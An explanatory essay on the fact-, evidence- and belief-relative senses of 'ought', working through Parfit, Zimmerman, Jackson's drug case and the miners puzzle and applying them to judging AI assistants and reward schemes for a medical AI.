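# Objective and subjective "ought" as standards for judging what an AI does

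## Three standards for a right action: facts, evidence and beliefs

Moral philosophers disagree about what makes an action right when the person acting did not know everything relevant. Some say it depends on the facts, including facts nobody knew. Others say it depends on the evidence the person had, and others on what the person actually believed. Philosophers usually call the two ends of this range "objective ought" and "subjective ought". For most of the last century, they argued using examples about doctors, drivers and borrowed books. The dispute now also matters for artificial intelligence, because anyone who calls an AI system aligned (roughly, doing what the people it works for want) needs a way to judge a system that means well but causes harm, or one that means harm but does good.

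Suppose a user asks an AI meal-planning assistant for a dinner recipe. It asks about allergies, and she truthfully says she knows of none, so it suggests noodles in peanut sauce. She has recently become allergic to peanuts without noticing, and the meal puts her in hospital for the night. One person might say the assistant acted wrongly because its suggestion harmed her. Another might reply that a careful cook with the same information would have suggested the same dish. They are judging the assistant by different standards, and neither is mistaken about what happened.

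### The three standards

The common names for these standards come from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011). *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out his definitions. Each starts from the phrase "wrong in the ordinary sense", which Parfit never defines and the essay takes to mean "mustn't be done".

An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we knew all the morally relevant facts. The matching "ought" refers to what the agent should do given all the facts, including those it doesn't know. By this standard the assistant should have left out the peanuts, even though nobody could have told it so.

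An act is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense if it would be wrong supposing we believed what the available evidence gives us decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true. The user's answer gave the assistant good reason to think peanuts were safe for her, so the recipe was right in this sense. Suppose instead that she had mentioned earlier in the conversation that satay made her lips swell, and the assistant had missed the connection. The recipe would then be wrong by the evidence as well as by the facts.

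An act is wrong in the *belief-relative* sense if it would be wrong supposing the agent's beliefs about the facts were true. The assistant that missed the remark about satay did nothing wrong in this sense, because it believed peanuts were safe for her, and if they had been, the recipe would have been fine. An act can also be wrong in this sense without being wrong given the facts. In an example from the same essay, someone takes candy from a baby and throws it in the dirt for fun, not knowing that it contains a deadly poison. The thief saves the child's life but still does wrong in the belief-relative sense. If the candy carried a legible warning that the thief ignored, the act is not wrong given the evidence either, and it is wrong only given the thief's beliefs.

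The evidence-relative definition depends on what counts as "available". The Philosophers' Magazine essay separates the evidence available from the evidence available *to the agent*, and for software the two differ widely. Suppose the assistant had permission to open the user's medical file but no particular reason to. The definition doesn't settle whether the file is part of the assistant's evidence, and until somebody decides, the evidence-relative standard gives no verdict on the recipe.

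Parfit's definitions suit flat beliefs, the kind that are simply true or false. An agent often has something less definite to go on. Suppose a user photographs a wild mushroom, and the assistant is 95 per cent confident that it is edible and 5 per cent confident that it is poisonous. Philosophers call such a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1, a *credence*. It makes little sense to ask what would be right if a credence of 0.95 were true. The usual remedy is *expected value*: multiply the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, and add up the results. Say a good meal is worth 10, a poisoning −1,000, and throwing the mushroom away 0. Then eating it has an expected value of

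0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−1,000) = 9.5 − 50 = −40.5,

and the assistant should tell the user to throw the mushroom away, although it thinks the mushroom is very probably fine. On these values eating comes out ahead only when the chance of poison is below about one in a hundred.

The same expected-value calculation gives the belief-relative ought when it uses the assistant's own credences, and the evidence-relative ought when it uses the probabilities that the evidence supports. The two answers can differ. If the photograph, properly read, warranted only a 0.5 per cent chance of poison, eating would have an expected value of 9.95 − 5 = 4.95, and the assistant would have been too cautious by the evidence-relative standard.

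Expected value also corrects the simpler rule that an agent ought to do what is probably best. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), Zimmerman first states his Subjective View as the claim that an agent ought to do what he believes is his best option. He first states his Prospective View, which is the evidence-relative standard, as the claim that an agent ought to do what is *probably* his best option. He warns that both formulas are extremely rough. The mushroom case shows one reason, since eating the mushroom is probably best but plainly a bad idea. A much-discussed case of a doctor with one safe drug and two risky ones illustrates the same problem.

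### Right act, decision, blame and motive

The assistant couldn't have known, and most people would say so first in its defence. That defence concerns blame, which is only one of four things people have in mind when they ask whether an agent acted well. The others are which act was right, how the agent should have made its decision, and what moved it to act.

A test of whether an act is right differs from a method for deciding what to do. "Do whatever will in fact turn out best" may be a true account of right action, but it is useless as an instruction to an assistant that cannot see the future. A workable instruction would be something like "ask about allergies, and mention common allergens anyway". Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used this distinction to defend the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Critics had objected that nobody could apply the theory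 in practice, and Bales answered that they had mistaken an account of what makes acts right for a method of choosing them. But Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should recommend deciding mostly by rules, and that it can be problematic to do so while denying that rules play any part in what makes an act right. An AI developer who trains a system to follow rules and then grades it on outcomes is open to a similar objection.

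Zimmerman points out that almost all moral philosophers separate the conditions for an act's being wrong from the conditions for the agent's deserving blame for it. An excuse removes the blame without making the act right. Someone who judges by the facts can therefore say that the peanut recipe was wrong and that the assistant had a perfect excuse. Pointing out that the assistant couldn't have known doesn't refute this view. Someone who doubts that software can deserve blame can still ask the remaining questions about it.

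Motive is separate from all three standards. H. A. Prichard, in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), observed that a man who pays his bills from fear of the county court has still done what he ought, though not *as* he ought. W. D. Ross, in the chapter *The General Nature of What Is Right* in his *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), added the example of a debtor who pays in the hope that having too much money will harm his creditor. Likewise, if an assistant ought to leave out the peanuts, it does what it ought even when it leaves them out only because its training rewarded cautious-looking answers.

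Ross also distinguished a motive from what he called "setting oneself" to bring something about. The honest debtor and the spiteful one have different motives, but both set themselves to pay. The distinction matters for intent alignment, which counts an AI as aligned when it is *trying* to do what its principal (the person or body it acts for) wants. Trying in this sense is much closer to setting oneself than to having a motive, and a system could try to help for many different reasons.

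### One "ought" or several

Does "ought" have three meanings, or is only one of the three standards correct? Sepielli's *Subjective and Objective Reasons* introduces the problem with the 2000 draft in American football. Teams picked 198 players before Tom Brady, who became one of the best quarterbacks ever. The San Francisco 49ers took Giovanni Carmazzi, who never played in a regular-season game. Should they have taken Brady? Some people say of course they should have. Others say no, because Carmazzi was the smart choice given what anyone could have known. Still others say that they should have in one sense and were right not to in another.

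Sepielli calls philosophers who give the last kind of answer *Dividers*. They accept both an objective and a subjective "ought" and study how the two are related. *Debaters* think there is a real question about which standard governs what we ought to do, and they argue for an answer. Dividers tend to think the Debaters' dispute is merely verbal, while Debaters tend to think the Dividers are avoiding the question.

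Zimmerman, a Debater, defends his side with an example. A doctor must choose among three treatments. One would in fact be best for the patient, she believes another would be best, and her evidence favours the third. She asks a well-informed friend what she ought to do, and the friend replies that she objectively ought to give the first, subjectively the second and prospectively the third. She could reasonably be frustrated by this answer, because she can give only one treatment and wants to know which.

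Sepielli argues that the doctor never faces this conflict in her own deliberation. If she is certain what is best, she does it, and the subjective question does not come up. If she is uncertain, thinking about what is objectively best does not guide her, and she falls back on the subjective ought. Sepielli defines this as her best *try* at doing what she has objective reason to do, so it does not compete with the objective ought. This seems right about someone deliberating, but it leaves out the friend, who knows more than she does and is the source of the conflict.

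Sepielli sees this and gives the Debater a further reply. When I act, I can't tell my own beliefs apart from the facts, but I can see when another person's beliefs seem to differ from them. When I decide whether to stop someone, or whether they owe me an apology, I can consider both their view of the facts and my own, and it seems I must know whether they acted wrongly, not just wrongly by one standard. Anyone evaluating an AI system is in the same position, with a log of the information the system had and knowledge of how things turned out. A Divider can answer by skipping the question of wrongness and asking directly whom to stop and who owes what to whom. For example, the company behind the meal planner might owe the user compensation even if the recipe was right on the evidence. This will often be enough for a written assessment, where the evaluator can record all three verdicts. It works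 less well when someone has to choose a single verdict to train the next system on, because they face the Debater's question again.

The Philosophers' Magazine essay takes a middle position, proposing a single sense of "wrong" that people apply relative to different things: all the facts, the agent's beliefs, or the evidence available to her. The essay then raises a difficulty about what it could mean to say that someone ought to do something *given only* that she promised. Whether a promise binds depends on other facts, such as whether she made it freely or under duress, so the promise alone doesn't settle what she ought to do. The essay does not resolve this difficulty and ends without a theory its authors are happy with.

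### Moore, Prichard and Ross

The modern dispute starts with G. E. Moore, who held in his *Ethics* (1912) that an act is right only if no alternative would actually have had better results. Broad (1914) compared this with Bertrand Russell's theory, which brought in *probable* consequences, and remarked that Moore's was simpler and at first sight much more paradoxical. He also noted how much use Moore made of justified praise and blame. If the facts decide whether an act is right, any credit a careful but unlucky person deserves has to come as praise, because the act itself was wrong.

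In his 1932 lecture *Duty and Ignorance of Fact*, Prichard asked whether a person's obligation depends on the situation or on the person's thoughts about it. One of his examples is a driver coming out of a side road. If the facts determine our duties, she has a duty to slow down only if there is traffic on the main road, and when she finds it empty she should conclude that she never had that duty, but hardly anyone thinks about precautions that way.

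Prichard's lecture changed Ross's mind. According to Zimmerman, Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930) takes the fact-relative view for granted, and Ross wrote in 1939 that he owed his "conversion" to Prichard. Ross had earlier considered a man who promises to return a book and posts it so carelessly that it arrives only by luck. He had said that this man did the right act, while a man who posted his book carefully but had it go astray did the morally better one. In 1939 he gave this up and held that duty requires the effort that the agent thinks likely to get the book to its owner. He also came to hold that nobody can have a duty to succeed, only a duty to set himself to do something, since a man who has become paralysed without knowing it makes the same effort as he would have made in health.

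Ross kept objective rightness as one genuine kind of rightness but changed his view of which kind we are obliged to aim at. He distinguished kinds of "right" but debated which of them we "ought" to aim at, which explains why Sepielli lists him among the Dividers while Zimmerman quotes him asking the Debaters' question. Zimmerman can find no justification for treating the two words differently, and it is hard to see one.

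Ross then went further, in a way that has probably done some harm to the word "subjective". An agent can be wrong about the circumstances and about what morality requires in them, and Ross decided that duty follows the agent's opinion on both. He admitted that this "double dose of subjectivity" might look dangerous, but he did not think that believing an act right makes it right. Whether an act fits a person's convictions is a matter of fact, and he thought a person whose convictions were mistaken should be rather ashamed of what he did.

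Parfit called Ross's further step the moral-belief-relative sense and distinguished it from the belief-relative one. Hansson (2010), in *Objective or Subjective ‘Ought’?*, likewise uses "subjective" to concern the agent's views on matters of fact, while the moral standard stays constant. So the belief-relative standard makes allowance for an agent that is wrong about the peanuts, but not for one that knows they will harm the user and sees nothing wrong in serving them. If the user is in fact allergic and the evidence shows it, that second agent acts wrongly by all three standards, however sincere its moral opinions.

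## The drug case and the miners case

Prichard and Ross argued against the fact-relative standard by pointing to facts an agent cannot know. In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson published a case that depends instead on something the agent does know. Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She can prescribe one of three drugs. One will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it completely. Of the other two, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, and Jill has no way to tell which is which. Which drug should she prescribe?

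Later versions of the case assign the letters to different drugs, so "the safe drug" and "the two risky drugs" are clearer names. Nearly everyone answers that Jill should prescribe the safe drug, even though she knows it isn't the best one for John. One of the risky drugs would do him more good, but she doesn't know which.

### The odds at which a risky drug is worth it

Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, puts numbers on the outcomes, which he admits are arbitrary. He makes the illness nastier and gives the safe drug uncomfortable side effects in place of an incomplete cure. At even odds the options come out like this:

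| Option | Possible outcomes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Safe drug | cure with side effects, +75 | 75 |
| Either risky drug | complete cure, +100, or death, −100 | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0 |
| No treatment | John stays ill, −50 | −50 |

If Jill finds a clue, and her credence that one particular risky drug is the cure rises to *p*, that drug's expected value is 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 200*p* − 100. This exceeds the safe drug's 75 only if *p* is above 0.875. If she is 80 per cent sure, the risky drug's expected value is 60, and she should still prescribe the safe one. The safe drug is a *hedge*, an option that the agent knows is not in fact the best but that has the highest expected value.

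The threshold depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (Smith 2011) reproduces Zimmerman's own version, which assigns 50 to a complete cure, 40 to the safe drug, 0 to no treatment and −100 to death. With those values, a risky drug has a higher expected value than the safe one only if the credence that it will cure the patient is above about 0.93.

A change in the values can reverse the verdict without changing the order of the outcomes. Suppose that the wrong risky drug, instead of killing John, left him with slightly worse side effects than the safe one, an outcome worth 60. The complete cure still ranks first, the safe drug second and the wrong risky drug last. But at even odds a risky drug now has an expected value of 80, and Jill should take the chance. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) quotes Allan Gibbard's general point that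 the fact-relative ought depends only on how the sure outcomes rank, while what to do under uncertainty also depends on how far apart they are.

Like the mushroom case, Jill's case is a counterexample to the rule of doing what is probably best, since at even odds that rule favours a risky drug. The rule of doing what she believes is best also fails, because there is no one drug that she believes is best, and she believes the safe one is not. None of her beliefs is false, but she lacks one piece of information, and only a standard that uses credences and values can determine what she ought to do without it.

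### The argument against the fact-relative ought

Put in numbered steps, the argument from Jill's case is short:

1. Jill ought to give John the safe drug.
2. Jill knows that the safe drug is not the best option in fact.
3. So what Jill ought to do is not what is best in fact.

Strictly, the example needs only that the safe drug is not the best. Jill's knowledge of this matters because it blocks a defence that goes back to Moore, who held that people can be justified in saying that they ought to do something, even when this is false, as long as it is very probably true. A careful but unlucky doctor could use that defence, but Jill can't, because she knows there is no chance that the safe drug is the best option. Kolodny and MacFarlane make this point about a case with the same structure.

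Defenders of the fact-relative standard can question whether "ought" has the same sense throughout the argument. In Spelman's *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief* (2017), a colleague later tells Jill which risky drug was the cure. Jill says, "I guess that means I should have prescribed" that one, and this seems true. If so, there is a sense of "should" in which she should have given the drug that was best in fact. The argument then shows only that there is another sense, which Sepielli's Dividers accept anyway. Peter Graham, who defends the fact-relative view, agrees that Jill should give the safe drug but takes this to be a pragmatic "should" that does not determine her moral obligations.

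Spelman responds by dropping "should" and asking whether Jill, on learning which drug was the cure, would admit that she had violated a moral obligation. He thinks she plainly wouldn't, and he concludes that she had no obligation to prescribe the cure. He seems right about what she would say, but it is weaker evidence than he takes it to be. Saying that someone violated a moral obligation sounds like an accusation, so Jill's reluctance may only reflect that nobody could blame her. Spelman himself ends up holding, given some further assumptions, that an act is wrong only if the agent deserves blame for it. Anyone who distinguishes wrongness from blame, as Zimmerman does, has reason to give less weight to how the phrase sounds.

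Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, defends the evidence-relative standard but agrees that the example alone is no argument, since a hardheaded opponent can deny that Jill ought to give the safe drug. Jackson did offer a reason, which is that a guide to action must in some sense be "present to the agent's mind", and Jill does not know which drug will cure John. Mason replies that the evidence-relative standard often fails this test too. If Jill is not reasonable enough to work out what a reasonable person would do with her evidence, the standard cannot guide her.

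Mason also notices that the case depends on there being a second-best option. An absolutist might hold that one must honour one's parents and that there is nothing good about nearly doing one's duty. Suppose someone knows that one option would dishonour their parents slightly, and that of two others, one would honour them and the other would dishonour them terribly, without knowing which is which. The absolutist has no reason to recommend the slight dishonour. Kolodny and MacFarlane think that most reasonable moral theories would recommend hedging, though they allow that some extreme ones might not.

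### The argument from conscientiousness

Zimmerman tries to show that the "ought" in Jill's case is the one that counts. He considers a person who asks what she ought to do because she wants to avoid doing wrong, and he holds that she never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong overall. This premise is fairly modest, since he allows that she may sometimes have to act without any belief about whether her act is wrong.

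Suppose that Jill is conscientious. She will give John the safe drug, since the others are far too dangerous. But she knows that a better drug is on the shelf, so if the fact-relative view were true, she could work out that giving the safe drug was wrong. She would then be deliberately doing wrong, which a conscientious person never does. Zimmerman concludes that the fact-relative view is false and turns to the evidence-relative view, on which Jill ought to give the safe drug.

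Smith objects that Zimmerman's premise draws a sharp line without good reason. Suppose Jill isn't sure which theory of obligation is true, and her evidence gives the fact-relative view a probability of 0.9998. If she prescribes the safe drug, she runs a 0.9998 risk of doing wrong. Zimmerman accepts that a conscientious person may run such risks, and prescribing the safe drug is still obviously wise. It stays wise at 0.99998 and at still higher probabilities. Yet once Jill believes that the act is wrong, Zimmerman's premise rules it out. This difference is hard to justify, particularly as most people would say that someone who is 99.98 per cent confident of something already believes it.

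Smith's other objection turns the argument on Zimmerman's own view. Harry is a doctor whose patient Renee has a moderately serious tremor. He can leave her untreated or choose between two treatments. Any of these might end in a cure, but each could also cost her the use of a limb: her right foot if he does nothing, her left hand with one treatment and her right hand with the other. Smith puts the worst cases at −30, −110 and −160. Harry has no idea of the probabilities. A reliable senior colleague tells him only that doing nothing does not maximise expected value. (Behind the remark are figures that the colleague keeps to herself, on which doing nothing is worth −24 and the left-hand treatment 7.)

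Smith thinks that a conscientious Harry would do nothing, because he would not risk one of Renee's hands just to avoid an act that he knows is wrong by the evidence-relative standard. If that is right, Zimmerman's reasoning rules out the evidence-relative standard just as it ruled out the fact-relative one, and replaces it with the rule of making the worst possible outcome as mild as one can. Someone could then rule out that rule in the same way, by inventing a doctor who lacked the information to apply it. Smith concludes that Zimmerman's argument is faulty, not that the rule about worst outcomes is the correct standard of obligation.

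Mason explains that whether Harry's case works depends on whose probabilities count. If the standard uses Harry's own beliefs, the colleague's remark tells him what is best given what *she* knows, but doing nothing may still be best given what he knows. If it uses the beliefs a reasonable person would have in his place, he can learn that doing nothing is wrong without learning which treatment is right. Mason gives a clearer example in which Jill knows that a more reasonable doctor could work out from the same evidence which risky drug was the cure. The evidence-relative standard then requires one of the risky drugs, but Jill still shouldn't pick one blindly. So Smith's objection is stronger against the evidence-relative standard than against the belief-relative one.

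Mason has a more basic doubt about arguing from conscientiousness. If the question is what a conscientious person will actually do, the answer is whatever she thinks best, which favours the belief-relative standard. If the question is what she would ideally hope to do, the answer is both to do what is really best and to act rationally, and conscientiousness doesn't decide between the two. Mason seems right. Zimmerman's premise is true of conscientious people, but they can hold any of the three views.

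### Keeping the objective verdict

Feldman thinks we can accept everything about Jill's predicament and still keep the fact-relative principle that the right act is the one with the best actual results. By that principle, Jill acts wrongly if she prescribes the safe drug. But on his view the risks excuse her, and nobody who understood her situation could reasonably blame her. According to Mason, Feldman had already discussed a similar case in a 1986 book and insisted that the doctor ought to prescribe whichever drug would actually be best.

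Feldman's main objection is that expected value doesn't solve the problem philosophers adopted it to solve, which is that people usually can't tell which act will have the best results. To follow it, Jill must list her alternatives and every possible outcome of each, then assign each outcome a value and a probability. Feldman notes that there are at least 24,000 prescription drugs in the United States, so with different doses and combinations she has well over a million alternatives, each with thousands of possible outcomes or more. If a real Jill tried this, John would be "dead and buried" before she finished. Using her own estimates doesn't help, because she has never considered most of the outcomes and has no opinion about how likely or how good they are. Some defenders of expected value say that rough guesses will do. Feldman answers that if guessing is allowed, she might as well guess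 which act will have the best results.

That last step fails in Jill's case. However carefully she guesses which drug will have the best results, she will pick one of the risky drugs. If she instead makes a rough guess about which drug has the highest expected value, she will pick the safe one, which is certain to keep John alive. She does not need to consider the million alternatives. With Feldman's values, she only has to judge whether she is more than seven-eighths sure which risky drug is the cure.

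Feldman grants that a doctor with a few options and known success rates may do well to calculate, although he thinks such cases are rare. In other cases he would have people consult an expert, follow conventional morality or, if little is at stake, flip a coin. He doesn't mean any of these as a universal method, and he also denies that maximising expected value makes an agent blameless. So he and his opponents would probably have Jill write the same prescription. But he has to say that a blameless doctor will knowingly do what she ought not to do. He also changes Jill's question. She asked what to give John, and he tells her how to stay above reproach, which may not be what worries her.

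Another reply is that Jill does a small wrong by giving the safe drug, but that this doesn't count against her because she does it to avoid risking a great wrong. Smith's verdict on Harry is similar, since Harry knowingly does what one standard forbids to keep Renee's hands out of danger. If this reply is right, Zimmerman's premise that conscientious people never knowingly do wrong is false.

Minimizing expected wrongness requires a measure of how wrong an act is. The natural one is *regret*, the value of the best available act minus the value of the act chosen. With Feldman's values, the safe drug has a regret of 25 for certain. A risky drug chosen at random has a regret of either 0 or 200, which averages 100. To minimize her expected regret, Jill should choose a risky drug only when 200(1 − *p*) is less than 25, which means her credence *p* that it is the cure must be above 0.875. The best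 available outcome is worth 100 whichever drug is the cure, so expected regret is always 100 minus expected value, and minimizing one always gives Jill the same answer as maximizing the other.

The drawback is that whether an act is wrong no longer affects Jill's decision, which depends on the sizes and probabilities of the possible wrongs. She also knowingly does wrong whenever she is prudent, which for a doctor might be every week. A defender of the fact-relative view can accept this, but "wrong" then means little more than "less than the best".

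Marking decisions only as right or wrong can encourage different choices from measuring how far they fall short of the best option. Suppose a developer trains a medical AI by marking a prescription right only if it was in fact the best one. The safe drug is never the best, so prescribing it is always marked wrong, while choosing blindly between the risky drugs is marked right half the time. This scheme rewards gambling with patients' lives. If the developer instead subtracts the regret, which is how much worse the result was than the best available, the safe drug loses 25 each time and the gamble loses 100 on average. Both schemes judge by the facts, but only the second, which measures how bad the mistakes were, favours the safe drug.

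### The miners

Donald Regan described a case like Jackson's earlier, in a footnote to *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), and Derek Parfit turned it into the version philosophers now use. Floodwater threatens ten miners, who are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B. Rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If they block one, all the water goes into the other.

| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B |
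|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | all saved | all drown |
| Block shaft B | all drown | all saved |
| Block neither | one drowns | one drowns |

If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one shaft saves five of them on average, while blocking neither saves nine for certain. The rescuers should block neither unless they are more than 90 per cent sure which shaft the miners are in. Blocking neither corresponds to the safe drug, and blocking one shaft or the other corresponds to the two risky drugs.

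Kolodny and MacFarlane noticed that the case makes trouble for logic as well as for ethics. Each of these sentences sounds true to the rescuers:

- We ought to block neither shaft.
- If the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block shaft A.
- If the miners are in shaft B, we ought to block shaft B.
- The miners are in shaft A or in shaft B.

But the last three seem to entail that the rescuers ought to block shaft A or ought to block shaft B, which contradicts the first sentence. The reasoning applies *modus ponens* to each shaft in turn. This rule allows one to infer "Q" from "if P, then Q" and "P".

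Defenders of the fact-relative view deny that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. Kolodny and MacFarlane answer that this makes "ought" useless for deciding what to do. Those who think "ought" depends on what the agent knows reject at least one of the conditionals. But then they have a hard time making sense of an adviser who knows that the miners are in A and tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block shaft A." The adviser isn't commenting on what follows from the rescuers' information, since they have already worked that out correctly.

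Distinguishing two senses of "ought" removes the contradiction, but it implies that the adviser, who means to disagree with the rescuers, is answering a different question from theirs. Two senses may also be too few. Kolodny and MacFarlane imagine an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are but knows more than the rescuers about how the water will flow. He can see that if they block neither shaft, the water will drown any miners in B and spare any in A, and that blocking A will cost one life wherever the miners are. He tells them to block A. That isn't best given all the facts, since leaving both open would be better if the miners are in A and blocking B would be better if they are in B. It isn't best on the rescuers' information either. His "ought" would need a third sense, and an adviser with other information would need a fourth.

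Kolodny and MacFarlane's solution is to deny that modus ponens holds without exception. They take "ought" to be relative to a body of information, and an "if" clause to add its content to that information temporarily. Once "the miners are in A" is added, the rescuers ought to block A, so the conditional is true. But even if the miners are in A, the rescuers don't know it, so relative to their information it is not true that they ought to block A. Kolodny and MacFarlane argue that most everyday uses of modus ponens still work, and that there are reasons independent of "ought" for giving up the exceptionless rule.

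Many logicians don't want to give up modus ponens because of the miners case. Charlow's *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Dominance Reasoning* reports a fairly broad consensus that the right view of logical consequence avoids the challenge. On this view, an argument is valid if anyone who *accepts* its premises must accept its conclusion, rather than if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are. A rescuer who accepts that the miners are in A has that as part of her information, so she must accept that she ought to block A. Modus ponens therefore remains valid, but arguing by cases fails, because a rescuer can accept that the miners are in one shaft or the other without accepting that they are in A or that they are in B. Charlow isn't satisfied with this defence of modus ponens and offers a new counterexample to the rule. Caso (2026), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*,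 takes up Kolodny and MacFarlane's demand that a theory of "ought" make the rule invalid.

Whichever logic is right, the puzzle explains why the fact-relative ought seems so natural when someone is making a decision. Jill, too, can say that if this drug is the cure, she ought to give it, and that if the other one is, she ought to give that. Both statements are acceptable, but even together they don't justify giving a risky drug.

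### Knowing part of what one objectively ought to do

Perhaps the trouble is only that Jill and the rescuers don't know what they objectively ought to do. Sepielli, in defending two "oughts", thought that anyone who did know would do it.

In *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, Muñoz and Spencer argue that even this is too simple. They distinguish two principles. According to the *Negative Link*, if you know that an act is objectively wrong, it can't be what you subjectively ought to do. The drug case and the miners case refute this principle, as most philosophers now accept. According to the *Positive Link*, if you know that you objectively ought to do something, you subjectively ought to do it. Muñoz and Spencer argue against the Positive Link, though it looks much safer.

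Their version has a hundred miners, and ten die if the rescuer does nothing. She knows that she objectively ought to block A or objectively ought to block B. If you ought to do one thing, and doing it involves doing another, you ought to do the other. For example, if you ought to go to Paris, you ought to go to France. Blocking either A or B involves blocking a shaft, so the rescuer knows that she objectively ought to block a shaft. But even though she knows this, she subjectively ought not to block one, because saving ninety miners for sure is better than an even chance of saving all hundred.

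One might reply that the Positive Link holds only for fully specific acts, such as blocking shaft A, and that "blocking a shaft" is too vague. Muñoz and Spencer think this restricts the link too much. Suppose an avalanche has trapped a hundred climbers in one of two caves, and the leader of a rescue team thinks they are equally likely to be in either. If the team goes to the wrong cave first, fifty climbers freeze. Ten more die on the way down unless the team brings snowmobiles. The leader doesn't know which cave the team should go to first, so she doesn't know which fully specific plan is best. But she does know that she ought to send snowmobiles, and she plainly should.

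The cases differ because snowmobiles save ten more climbers whichever cave the team visits first, whereas blocking a shaft saves ten more miners or kills ninety more, depending on the shaft. Muñoz and Spencer try a principle on which an agent should do whatever she knows would be better however she settles her other choices. Even that principle fails if the choices are connected. They imagine a leader whose record shows that she picks the empty cave first 90 per cent of the time when she sends snowmobiles, and half the time when she doesn't. She can expect to save 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 55 climbers with snowmobiles and 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65 without them, so she should leave them behind. Muñoz and Spencer conclude that the objective "ought" has no special authority over a decision, and that knowledge of how good the outcomes would be is what guides an agent well.

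Yetter Chappell (2020), in *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts*, rejects the step from "you ought to block A" to "you ought to block a shaft". He argues that whether the rescuer objectively ought to block a shaft depends on which shaft she would block. If she would block the empty one, then blocking a shaft would kill everybody, and a well-meaning adviser who knew all the facts would answer no if asked only whether to block a shaft. If so, the rescuer doesn't know that she objectively ought to block a shaft, and the puzzle doesn't arise.

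Muñoz replied in the comments that she could block A, and that the badness of blocking B doesn't count against blocking a shaft. But he and Spencer agree that "yes" would be bad advice if the adviser could say nothing more. Spencer added that ethicists might do better to study the "ought" that Yetter Chappell has in mind, even if it isn't what the English word means. Yetter Chappell suspects that the issue is largely terminological. He is probably right about the word, but Jill can decide without settling what it means, because she can be certain that one of the risky drugs is best for John and still have no good reason to choose either.

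## Objectivism, prospectivism and subjectivism: the arguments for each

In the drug case, objectivists, who hold the fact-relative standard, have to say that Jill objectively ought to give John one of the risky drugs, which is hard to accept as an answer to her question. Many of them tolerate this because their view fits two ordinary habits well. People take advice from those who know more than they do, and they look things up before they decide. Both habits suggest that "What ought I to do?" already has an answer, which better information would reveal. Prospectivists, who hold the evidence-relative standard, and subjectivists, who hold the belief-relative standard, have to explain these habits differently.

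### Taking advice

Suppose a colleague who knows which risky drug is the cure tells Jill, while she is deciding, "You ought to give him this one." This is the only good advice he could give. It also seems true, and Jill will defer to it. But if what she ought to do depends on her evidence, his advice looks false, because on the evidence she had when he spoke, she ought to give the safe drug.

Peter Graham's version, which Mason discusses, does not involve drugs. A man has promised to turn on a light at six o'clock. It is six, but all his evidence indicates that it isn't. A friend who knows about the promise and the correct time tells him that he is morally obliged to turn on the light. Graham argues that the friend speaks truly, that no plausible theory basing obligation on the agent's own perspective is compatible with this, and that objectivism is therefore true. Mason answers that Graham's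 first step begs the question, because anyone who ties obligations to the agent's evidence will deny that the friend's remark is straightforwardly true, however natural it sounds.

Someone who denies this still has to explain what advisers are doing. Zimmerman says the adviser tells a lie that he is morally obliged to tell. Mason finds this clumsy and suggests that "You ought to give him this one" is short for something like "The evidence from my point of view favours this one." Jill would ask her colleague what his evidence was, rather than reply that he had said something false or simply obey him.

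Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, also defends the evidence-relative standard, but he thinks that replies of this kind concede too much. If the colleague is talking about his evidence and Jill about hers, he is answering a different question from hers, which is the same problem that two senses of "ought" caused in the miners case. She also has nothing to take back when she says, "You're right." Kiesewetter rejects an older reply too, which he traces to Prichard and Ross. On that reply, the colleague predicts a truth that he is about to bring about, since his speaking changes Jill's evidence, much as telling a motorist "You want to go left at the light" makes it true that he wants to. Kiesewetter calls this a confession of failure, because the advice is still false when the colleague gives it.

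Because an agent's evidence changes, a prospectivist has to say whether the evidence that counts is what she has when somebody makes the judgement or what she has when she must act. Kiesewetter's own solution is to choose the time of the act, a view he calls *static perspectivism*. The colleague's advice is then literally true, because by the time Jill writes the prescription she will know what he knows. Two reasons unrelated to advice also support this choice. Nobody who thinks that evidence matters would say that what Jill ought to have done last year depends on what she has found out since. And if Jill knew that other people in the room could identify the cure, she wouldn't say that she ought to give the safe drug, but that she didn't yet know what she ought to do.

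Kolodny and MacFarlane object that the colleague may be out of earshot. Jill's evidence then never improves, so the view implies that she ought to give the safe drug even though the colleague knows which drug would cure John. Kiesewetter accepts this, and it is hard to see what else Jill could responsibly do. If she hears the colleague but distrusts him, the verdict depends on whether her distrust is justified. If it isn't, she had the evidence and failed to use it, so she ought to have given the cure.

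A more awkward case is a bystander who knows the answer but keeps it to himself and tells Jill, "You ought to give him the safe drug." Kiesewetter thinks this remark is true but misleading, because people who say such things imply that they are using the best information they can offer. An objectivist will want to go further and say that the bystander has told her to do the wrong thing.

### Looking for evidence

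Graham also argues that when we get new information, we take ourselves to be finding out what our obligations were all along. Jill's later remark that she should have prescribed the cure fits this, but Mason thinks she could just as naturally say that she did what she ought to have done.

The search for evidence makes a better argument for objectivism. Suppose Jill must choose a drug for John tomorrow and spends tonight reading medical journals. She would say that she is trying to find out what she ought to give him, and an objectivist can take this literally. On the static view, what she ought to give him tomorrow depends on the evidence she has tomorrow. If she goes to bed now, she ought to give him the safe drug, and she already knows that. Reading would change the answer rather than reveal it, and she could get an equally true answer with less effort by not reading.

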